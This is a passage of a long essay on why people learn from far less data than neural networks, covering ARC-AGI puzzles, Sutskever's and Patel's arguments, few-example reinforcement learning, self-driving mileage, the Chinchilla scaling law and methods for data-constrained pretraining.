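Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. ARC Prize credits the model's score to better reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the previous version, Claude Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though he can't tell from his tests what Anthropic trained the model on.

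If a model outputs the rules of a game before its first move, it has recognised the type of game rather than learned the rules from playing it. The players in Dubey and colleagues' study similarly recognised a key and a door. Practice on a million similar games would be an outer loop that gives the model a strong prior for the next one. People's experience also gives them a strong prior, though from far fewer games.

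These results therefore don't show that a network could learn as quickly as a person from the same starting point, but they count against the claim that deep learning can't produce a fast learner. With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra needed about as few actions as a good human player in games it hadn't seen. Six months earlier, the best models had scored almost nothing.

### The prior in a simple puzzle

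Tests that seem to need no prior knowledge can still favour people. In ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, the solver sees two to four pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* states that no prior knowledge helps with these puzzles beyond core ideas such as objects and geometry.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that people also draw on what they have learned from looking at the world. A person sees the grid as a picture, while a language model usually gets it as a string of numbers, one row after another. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 places apart in the string. Most people would struggle to spot a mirror image in such a string.

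Hu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 18 million weights from scratch, using only 400 ARC puzzles and about 1,000 extra examples of each generated by a computer program. For each new puzzle, they trained it a little further on that puzzle's two to four examples and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. With two guesses per puzzle, the network solved 54.5 percent. A combination of several networks solved 60.4 percent, compared with 60.2 percent for the average person.

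Much of this came from assumptions about pictures that the researchers built in. They gave the network each cell's position in two dimensions and had it process neighbouring cells together. They also trained it on shifted and enlarged copies, from which it learned that a pattern keeps its meaning when it moves or grows. Without these features, its score would have been 27.7 percentage points lower, or about half what it was.

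This approach has only been shown to work well on the easier puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second test, the combined networks solved 11 percent, while people can collectively solve all of it. Hu and colleagues also tested a network without the 400 training puzzles, so that it started each new puzzle with random weights. It still solved 26.4 percent of the easier puzzles. A network with a good prior for pictures could therefore learn the rule in about a quarter of these puzzles from the same two to four examples that a person gets, without practice on other puzzles.

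## Learning mathematics, programming and driving

Video games are new, but they are full of objects, paths and obstacles, which animals have dealt with for hundreds of millions of years. Algebra and programming are further from anything evolution could have prepared people for, which is why Sutskever bases his case on them.

### Skills too new for selection

Sutskever accepts evolution as an explanation for human skill at seeing and moving, since squirrels also needed to move well. He told Patel that by the age of five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having seen little beyond his parents' house, and he accepts that evolution may explain this too. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. From this he infers that people "might have just better machine learning,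 period".

Sutskever's argument is about how people learn, regardless of what they end up knowing. When Patel said that models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding, Sutskever didn't dispute it. He compares two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and does very well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first, but with even more practice.

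Evolution has had little time to adapt people to writing or programming. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. Selection could have added 25 bytes to the genome since then at one bit per generation, or 15 kilobytes at 600 bits per generation, spread across all the genes under selection. Few people could read for most of those generations, and programming is only about three generations old.

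But a new skill can rely on old abilities. In what the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls neuronal recycling, people learn to read or calculate by reusing brain circuits that evolved for something else. Readers of very different scripts use much the same small patch of visual cortex to recognise words. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, some of whom had learned to read as children, some as adults and some not at all. In better readers, this patch responded more strongly to written words and slightly less to faces.

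Writing has also changed to suit the brain. Mark Changizi and colleagues compared about a hundred writing systems in 2006 and found that the most common ways for strokes to meet, such as in an L or a T, are also the most common ways for edges to meet in natural scenes. Scribes had thousands of years to adapt letters to human vision, which was too little time for people to evolve to read them.

Similar evidence exists for Sutskever's examples. Marie Amalric and Dehaene found in 2016 that when professional mathematicians judged advanced statements, they used brain areas that also respond to simple numbers. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that reading computer code mainly engages brain areas that people use for many kinds of hard problems.

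Recycling therefore means that people may have inherited help even with a new skill. Sutskever's conclusion could still be right, because a learner has to put the old circuits to new use from a modest number of examples, and being good at that may be what he means by better machine learning. It is an open question whether people do this better than neural networks, which also reuse what they have. For example, a network evolved on photographs quickly learned to read house numbers.

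Sutskever's explanation of fast learning also includes something inherited. He says a learner driver can tell at once how badly the lesson is going, without waiting for a grade. In reinforcement learning, this running estimate is called a value function. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and still spoke well and solved puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggests that evolution hardcoded how emotions shape the human value function. If so, evolution helps people learn programming even though none of their ancestors programmed.

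### How quick people are at mathematics

In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, pupils have roughly 1,100 hours of mathematics lessons by about the age of fifteen. If each worked example or exercise takes three minutes, that is 22,000 of them, and most fifteen-year-olds still can't solve competition problems.

Someone has usually chosen a learner's examples carefully. John Sweller and Graham Cooper showed in 1985 that students who studied worked solutions in algebra learned to solve similar problems faster than students who spent the time solving problems themselves. The advantage didn't extend to problems of a different kind. A teacher can also point to the line where a solution went wrong, whereas a model in ordinary reinforcement learning gets one score for the whole attempt.

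Good teaching still can't account for the difference in quantity. At 200 tokens each, 22,000 examples come to 4.4 million tokens. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the mathematical part of Llama 3's training text at 3.7 trillion tokens, over 800,000 times as much. That text covers far more mathematics than any school does, but even allowing for that, Sutskever has a large gap to explain.

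### A hundred professors for one skill

Patel argues that models need more teaching than people to learn a new skill, even if pretraining counts as their equivalent of evolution and schooling. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want a pretrained model to have. The experts write sample solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Patel cites job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who can write realistic securities filings.

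The model then practises far more than a student would. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. One popular method, GRPO, has the model try a problem several times and gives each attempt the value

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will get a right answer in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight. Patel thinks companies need so many expert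 solutions because a model must have some chance of success before it can learn from practice.

Amodei replies that the training environments are meant to be broad enough for the model to generalise to skills outside them. Training began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. He told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

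If he is right, it is a mistake to count all the training in an environment towards the skill it is named after, just as a language student who reads a cookery book is mainly learning the language. He gave no figures for how many examples the hundredth skill needs compared with the tenth, which would have made his reply more convincing. Sutskever suspects that researchers choose environments for a less useful reason, which is that they resemble the benchmarks the researchers want to do well on. That would explain why a model can score highly on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

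Patel's comparison also sets a higher standard for models than for people. Someone who picks up a new programming language in a fortnight can write useful programs in it, whereas a company wants its model to satisfy millions of users with different requests. A pretrained model may need very little data to meet a modest standard. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

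### One problem, or a thousand

Several experiments have tested how few examples a pretrained model needs to improve at mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single problem. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on 817 problems with full written solutions. The table gives scores on MATH500, a set of 500 school competition problems, and on the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition.

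| Starting model | Further training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, 1 problem | 74.4% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, 1,209 problems | 75.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 40.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, 1 problem | 45.8% | 7.9% |
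| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 79.4% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, 817 selected solutions | 94.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, 100,000 ordinary solutions | 59.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | Fine-tuning, 817 selected solutions | 60.4% | 10.0% |

(The scores for the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are the best on each test at any point in training. At the point with the best average over six tests, one problem and 1,209 problems both gave 73.6 percent on MATH500.)

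One of the single problems that worked well for training asks for the speed of the wind given its pressure on a sail. Before any training, the model could already do every step except the last, finding the cube root of 2,048. The answer used for marking, 12.8, was slightly wrong, since the cube root is about 12.7. The model soon got full marks on this problem, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand further training steps.

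However, the model tried its one problem 1,024 times in every step, or about two million times in 2,000 steps. It learned from fewer distinct problems than any student does, but from far more attempts.

Much of the improvement also had little to do with mathematics. The untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never gave an answer, so part of the gain came from learning to finish in the right format. Wang and colleagues raised the MATH500 score to 63.4 percent just by rewarding the model for varied output, whether or not its answers were correct. Llama gained much less from the same single problem. The Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. When another group gave a larger version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem in 2025, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time.

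Fine-tuning on a few solutions has given large gains elsewhere too. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 questions with worked solutions and reached 50 percent on the 2024 AIME. When they also added the word "Wait" each time the model tried to stop, so that it checked its work, the score rose to 57 percent. (The competition has 30 problems, so the extra word was worth about two of them.)

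Training on small sets like these depends on a lot of earlier work. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions, using other models to discard the easy ones, and took some of the solutions from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. The solutions for s1 came from Google's Gemini and, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version used DeepSeek-R1 instead. Both models therefore learned from the output of models that had already been trained to solve such problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had also been fine-tuned on over a million examples before it was trained on the 817.

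Qwen1.5, in the last row of the table, has the same design and number of weights as Qwen2.5, but its pretraining included less and poorer mathematics. Training on the same 817 examples took it to only 10 percent on the AIME. This is the best evidence that the examples worked when the model already knew the mathematics and had to learn how to use it, by writing at length and checking each step. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes from the 1,000 examples in s1 that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights.

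### Whether the training adds new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for latent ability by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises its chance on the first to 60 percent but lowers its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2 percent to 30 percent. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model has a 92 percent chance of solving each one, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first but still cannot solve the second.

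Real models behaved much like this. After reinforcement learning, they did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models did better on every mathematics test when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, an original model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one with sound reasoning for most problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

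Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much the training changes. They had an untrained model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, replacing its next token with the trained model's preferred token wherever the two differed. Replacing about 4 percent of tokens raised the score from 10.0 percent to 18.4 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for the trained model, and so recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement from training. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the improvement.

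Four percent of the tokens can still contain a lot of skill. A club player would win many more games if a grandmaster chose one move in every 25, but those wins wouldn't show that the club player already had the skill. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the borrowed tokens with simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" at set points, and the rules didn't work nearly as well. They say it is still an open question whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. The models in these two studies were fairly small, and companies now do much more reinforcement learning.

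These experiments only partly address Patel's point. They show that a pretrained model can improve a lot from a few examples when it already has most of the ability. But the same is true of his programmer, who already understands loops, variables and functions and only has to learn the new language's syntax for them. A fair test would use the same material to teach the person and the model a skill equally far from what each can already do, and would count attempts as well as examples.

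### Learning to drive

Driving is as recent as programming, but it relies on sight and movement, so even Sutskever allows that evolution may explain much of how fast people learn it. He estimates that a teenager needs 10 hours of practice, Patel estimates 20, and others estimate 30. At 30 miles an hour, 20 hours is 600 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, over 300,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its self-driving software.

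Patel says that the gap is still a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 if one adds the teenager's sixteen years of life. Sixteen years contain about 85,000 waking hours. At the same speed, Waymo's miles took 6.7 million hours, about 80 times as long, and Tesla's took 330 million, about 4,000 times as long. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla's miles but not Waymo's road miles. Neither total is quite the amount of training data, because Tesla can use only a small part of what its customers' cars record, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

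The teenager already has experience close to driving before the first lesson. Someone who spends half an hour a day in cars has been a passenger for nearly 3,000 hours by sixteen, about a hundred times as long as the lessons take. A passenger can learn how traffic behaves and what the signs mean, and then learn to use the pedals, steer and judge speed in the lessons.

The two learners also reach different levels of skill. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Nobody has published how many miles Waymo's system would need to drive as well as a teenager who has just passed the test.

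Companies drive some of the miles to prove that the cars are safe, which takes far more driving than learning does. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless car would have to go 275 million miles without a death for its maker to be 95 percent sure that it is no worse than the American average, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An examiner passes a teenager after less than an hour, on the assumption that someone who drives well on a short route will also respond safely to events that the test didn't include, such as a child running into the road.

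A network doesn't need many examples to learn ordinary steering. In 2016, engineers at Nvidia trained a small convolutional network from scratch on 72 hours of people driving. On a typical trip, a person had to take over about twice every ten minutes. Counting each intervention as six seconds, the network steered by itself about 98 percent of the time. It only kept to the road, while people handled turns and lane changes. Most later work has focused on rarer situations, where people can use knowledge they gained outside cars. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow, perhaps without ever having seen this happen while driving.

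Byrnes allows for all this earlier learning when he argues that no known algorithm could drive after eighteen years of general experience and 30 hours of practice. If one could, he thinks someone would have done it by now, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. One reply is that the resulting network would be too large to run on a car's computer. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, which is a tiny fraction of the number of connections in a brain. A small network needs more data to reach the same level, so the companies train theirs on more miles of driving.

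The size of the car's computer can't be the whole answer, because researchers can test a network's driving outside a car. A company could run a very large model in a data centre and give it 30 hours of practice in a realistic simulator. Nobody has reported success at this. One defender of existing methods gives a 60 percent chance that a hugely enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the program that learned Atari games in two hours, could match human drivers after about two years of driving. That is less experience than a teenager's whole life but far more than a course of lessons. He also concedes that teaching a model to drive the way people learn would take a few ideas that nobody has yet.

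Patel notes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach networks complex, open-ended work with such machines. Better hands can't explain the person's advantage, because both use the same arm. An inherited talent for controlling movement still could, so the comparison is better evidence that people need less data for this kind of work than that they have a better general learning method.

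### When inefficient learning pays

A large gap in sample efficiency need not matter much for business. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train that person, who could then work on only one project at a time. A company can afford to train a model this way because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

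This works best for tasks that many people do in much the same way. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, also involve daily problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than today. He says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a way for models to learn from less data.

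If a company spends 10 million dollars collecting data for a skill and training a model on it, and the model saves 20 dollars each time someone uses the skill, the company breaks even after 500,000 uses. Office workers around the world might reach that number within days for a common task such as formatting a report, but a dozen clerks at one firm would never reach it for a procedure that changes every year. If a model could learn the skill from a hundredth of the data at a hundredth of the cost, 5,000 uses would be enough.

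## Training networks when data are scarce and computing is not

For most of the history of language models, developers had more text than they had the computing power to train on. Processing a new page takes no longer than repeating an old one, and a network usually learns more from it, so they kept adding new pages. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the text on the web now grows by 3 percent a year while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how good a network can get with a fixed amount of text and almost unlimited computation.

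### A formula for size and data

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 networks and fitted a scaling law to the results. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team built with its help:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. E is the part of the loss that no network can remove, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

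Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best network for a given amount of computation. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed budget, a network 1 percent larger gets 1 percent less data. That lowers the second term by 0.34 percent and raises the third by 0.28 percent. At the best split the two changes cancel, so the second term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the third.

Patel uses the formula to ask how much data a network could save by being larger. With unlimited weights the second term disappears, so the third can grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. Since the third term is proportional to 1/D^b, the data can shrink by a factor of

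(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten and says other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024. Their values, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give a factor of about 7.

The starting point matters much more than the constants. If a model has trained on ten times the optimal amount of data for its size, unlimited weights would save a factor of 29 with either fit. Companies often go further than that, because a small network is cheaper to run once millions of people use it. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 has 8 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, a network of unlimited size could reach the same loss with 90 billion, a saving of nearly 170-fold. (The original constants give 55-fold.)

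A person's 200 million words come to about 270 million tokens, still over 300 times fewer than 90 billion. According to the original formula, a network of unlimited size trained on those 270 million tokens would only match a network with 90 million weights, smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, trained on 2.3 billion tokens. If the formula applies to brains, their size can't explain why people learn so much from so few words.

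### The brain as a very large network

Those who think size explains much of the gap point out that brains evolved under different limits from those engineers face. A lifetime is short, so an animal can't get much more data, but it can grow a larger brain if it finds enough food. The Chinchilla team recommended training language models on about 20 tokens per weight, whereas the human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, or over 500,000 for each token of language a person takes in.

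The formula gives this argument little support. Suppose a model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's guess for the largest current ones, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A model 30 times larger, with 150 trillion weights, would reach the same loss with about half as much data, or a little under a third as much with the corrected constants.

The argument also treats one synapse as one weight, which is its weakest step. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, so a brain might be equivalent to a much larger network than its synapse count suggests. Byrnes doubts that the extra complexity is useful. Similarly, a physicist may need 22 numbers to describe a transistor that a computer uses only as a switch. A brain also can't share weights as a convolutional network does, so it may need many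 synapses to do the work of one weight.

According to the formula, the exchange rate hardly matters, because a network with trillions of weights has little to gain from more. The rate matters only if the formula fails for very large networks trained on very little data, and there are good reasons to think it might. The formula was fitted to networks with at most about 16 billion weights, trained on at least 5 billion tokens, nearly always used once each. A brain has almost 10,000 times as many synapses as the largest of these networks had weights, and a person gets about a twentieth as many words as the smallest number of tokens used. The formula also adds separate penalties for limited size and limited data, so extra weights can't help a network learn more from each example. Orhan's formula for video, which multiplies the two terms, does allow this.

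Byrnes thinks the story of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent but wrong. Brains keep learning throughout life, for example, and the small circuits of the cortex don't look like the layers of a transformer.

### Going over the same text again

The simplest way to save data is to use it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, extends the Chinchilla formula to repeated text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same extension, in which U different tokens, seen in E passes, are worth

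U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))]

fresh tokens. For ordinary language models, Muennighoff's team put R at about 15.4. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and 16 passes are worth 10.6. The total can never exceed 1 + R, or 16.4, however often the network rereads the text. The team also found that mixing in computer code let them stretch scarce text about twice as far, though code is itself extra data.

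The upper limit is too optimistic for ordinary training. Kim and colleagues found that after enough passes through its training text, a network gets worse at predicting new text. It overfits, meaning it learns accidents of the training text, such as which word followed another on one page, at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Muennighoff's team knew about this and left out most of the runs in which it happened.

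### Restraining networks and combining them

Kim and colleagues then looked for training methods whose results keep improving as computation grows. They trained every network on the same 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words. Their baseline was the standard method, with the best number of passes over the text and the best network size. Its results stopped improving at about 600 million weights, and a network with 1.4 billion did worse.

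The first change was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. A network can then keep a large weight only if many examples support it, which makes chance patterns harder to memorise. The best setting for the largest networks was over 30 times the usual value. With this stronger decay, larger networks again did better than smaller ones.

The second change was ensembling, which means training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. One explanation for why this helps, from theoretical work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, is that a single network tends to learn to use only one of several useful clues. Networks that start from different random weights learn to use different clues, so together they use more of them.

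| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data saved by the largest networks trained | Data saved with unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with repeated passes | 3.75 | – | – |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 3.75-fold | 5.2-fold |

(The last two losses, like the last column, are projections for networks and ensembles of unlimited size.)

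With strong weight decay, the losses of single networks followed 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of weights in billions. Kim and colleagues note that the exponent is three times Chinchilla's 0.34, and infer that size helps more when a network makes better use of its data. But a higher exponent also means that the benefit runs out sooner. At 1.4 billion weights the first term is 0.035, so a larger network could lower the loss by at most that much. On this evidence, a network as large as a brain would learn little more from 200 million tokens than one with 1.4 billion weights. The fit is based on only four network sizes, however, and a brain is about 100,000 times larger than the biggest.

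The final model doesn't have to be large. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight networks to generate new text, then trained one network, an eighth of the ensemble's total size, on that text and the original. The smaller network kept 83 percent of the improvement. Even when a single network of the same size generated the new text, the network trained on that text and the original did better than the one that generated the text.

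The researchers' largest saving in data came from a pretrained model. They took a version of Llama with 3 billion weights and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving. However, the single model used another team's settings. With 4 billion tokens, updating the weights after smaller batches of text raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and the model trained on 73 billion might also have improved with smaller batches.

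### A contest with 100 million tokens

In 2026 the company Q Labs set up Slowrun, a contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text with no practical limit on computation. The text contains about 75 million words, a little less than a child hears from adults by age eighteen at the Denver rate. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with 1.8 billion weights per network.

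An ensemble of eight networks, each trained for 32 passes, already did as well as an ordinary model would with about ten times the data. To improve on this, Mandal and colleagues collected many networks from the same few runs. They alternated between large training steps, which moved the weights to a new region, and small ones, which let the weights settle, and saved a copy every two passes. Two 128-pass runs gave them 128 copies in total. They weighted each copy's predictions by how much it helped on text that none of the copies had trained on.

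After the first few copies, each new one also learned to match the probabilities produced by the copy before it. Suppose a text reads "the vet examined the cat". In ordinary training, the network learns only that "cat" came next. The earlier copy might give 30 percent to "dog", 25 percent to "cat" and almost nothing to "invoice", so the new copy also learns which other words would have made sense. The earlier copy learned these probabilities from the same text, so the method adds no information, but it makes the information already in the text easier to learn.

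With the total kept at 256 passes, the data saving rose from about 10-fold to about 12-fold. Increasing the total to 960 passes raised it only to 12.9-fold. Those 960 passes meant processing 96 billion tokens to get a result that an ordinary model would reach with 1.3 billion different tokens.

The resulting ensemble scored 49 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science tests on which guessing gives about 25 percent. A teenager who had heard a similar number of words would do much better, but would also have gone to school and observed the physical world directly.

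### Making more text out of the same text

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, though many documents share a subject. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a way to use these links. A program first finds pairs of similar documents in the training text, such as the paper that introduced the transformer and code that implements it (an example from *Continually self-improving AI*). A model then learns to write one document in a pair from the other, and finally writes new documents based on the whole collection.

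For the same amount of training, networks with 3 billion weights did better with these extra documents than with repeated passes over the originals. They got up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given them. If scores rise by the same amount each time the data double, that is equivalent to having about six times as much text. The program used a separate pretrained model to find the pairs, so the method isn't quite limited to the original data.

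Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, begin with data that contain no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change step by step according to the same rule. Each grid had 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states, and a small random network determined each cell's next state from the cells around it. Every sequence had a new rule, so a transformer had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. Garg and colleagues taught their transformer the same kind of in-context learning with linear rules.

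After 164 million tokens of this, Lee and colleagues trained the networks on ordinary text, code or mathematics. These networks generally needed 1.3 to 1.6 times less data to reach the same level as networks that had skipped the first stage. Their final perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 4 to 6 percent lower.

The method is interesting as a model of evolution because a short recipe can generate all the data, as with the waves that cross an animal's retina before its eyes open.

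But the gain can depend on the network's random starting values. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) repeated one of the experiments and found that automata improved perplexity by 5.4 percent. Giving the lists of numbers that represent tokens smaller random starting values improved the ordinary network by 9.0 percent, and the automata then made no difference. When total computation was equal, no network trained partly on automata or other artificial data predicted text better than one trained only on real text, even if that meant rereading the same 100 million tokens.

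Training on automata did help when it was added to the full training on text, but only when there was little text. The benefit appeared at 50 million and 100 million tokens and was gone at a billion. One would expect this from a useful prior, since a learner with enough data can find the same patterns without it. Stern and colleagues also found that networks quickly lost their skill with automata once they moved on to text. Mixing automata into the text throughout training prevented this, but didn't clearly make the networks better at language.

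### Whether the savings multiply

| Method | Compared with | Data saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited size, by the Chinchilla formula | The best split of computation | 7- to 8.5-fold |
| Four passes | One pass | 3.7-fold |
| Weight decay and ensembles of unlimited size | The best repeated training | 5.2-fold |
| New documents from old ones | Repeated passes | Up to about 6-fold |
| Cellular automata first | Text only | 1.6-fold at best |
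| Best Slowrun entry described above | An ordinary model | 12.9-fold |

Some of these savings combine: adding ensembles more than doubled the saving from weight decay alone. But most of the methods overlap, because they give a network more capacity or more practice on the same text. The 5.2-fold saving already assumes unlimited size, so multiplying it by the saving in the first row would count size twice. The gain from automata disappeared with a better starting point, and rereading real text worked better than every kind of artificial data Stern and colleagues tried at that scale.

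Multiplying the highest figure from each of the first five rows anyway gives an inflated saving of about 1,600-fold. Qwen 3 trained on about 135,000 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads, so even with that saving it would use over 80 times as many as a person. With the 12.9-fold saving measured in Slowrun, it would use about 10,000 times as many.

Those remainders, however, come from comparing learners with unequal levels of knowledge. On questions such as the one about the barking dog, GPT-2 needed about 300 times as many words as a five-year-old to do equally well. If a 13-fold saving in data, measured by loss, carried over to that test, a network would still need about 23 times as many words as the child. That is a big assumption, but better training also greatly improved grammar in the BabyLM contest, where one entry beat the best baseline with a tenth of the words.

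### More computation, or a different curve

Some people expect known methods to close most of the gap with more computation. They can point out that hardly anyone tried to make models learn from less text while text was plentiful. Most of the savings in the table date from 2025 and 2026. Patel instead infers that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

A different curve would mean a larger exponent b in the formula, so the loss would fall faster as data grow. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that b was between 0.23 and 0.24 for all three methods. At that rate, a learner needs about 19 times as much data to halve the part of the loss that data can remove. The better methods saved roughly the same proportion of data at every scale, so they shifted the curve without making it steeper. This supports Patel, though the measurement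 is rough because it used only four amounts of data per method.

A steeper curve wouldn't require a new learning rule. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in theory, and to some extent with real photographs, that a learner can beat the usual power law by training only on the most informative examples. Children may benefit in the same way, since they choose what to look at and ask about. But Sorscher's team selected examples from a larger collection, which requires judging the discarded examples too.

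Investors are now funding the search for new ways to train models. The laboratory Flapping Airplanes raised 180 million dollars to build models that need far less data, as Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) reports. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, and it may replace gradient descent altogether. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded a second such company, Core Automation.

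Training a network with 150 trillion weights on a person's 270 million tokens would directly test the argument from size. Going through the tokens 256 times would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^27 needed to train a model with 5 trillion weights on 36 trillion tokens. The network's weights alone would fill the memory of over 2,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and training would need several times as much memory. Nobody has reported trying it. The fit by Kim and colleagues suggests that the network would do little better than one with a few billion weights. If it came close to a person instead, the case for a missing learning method would be much weaker.
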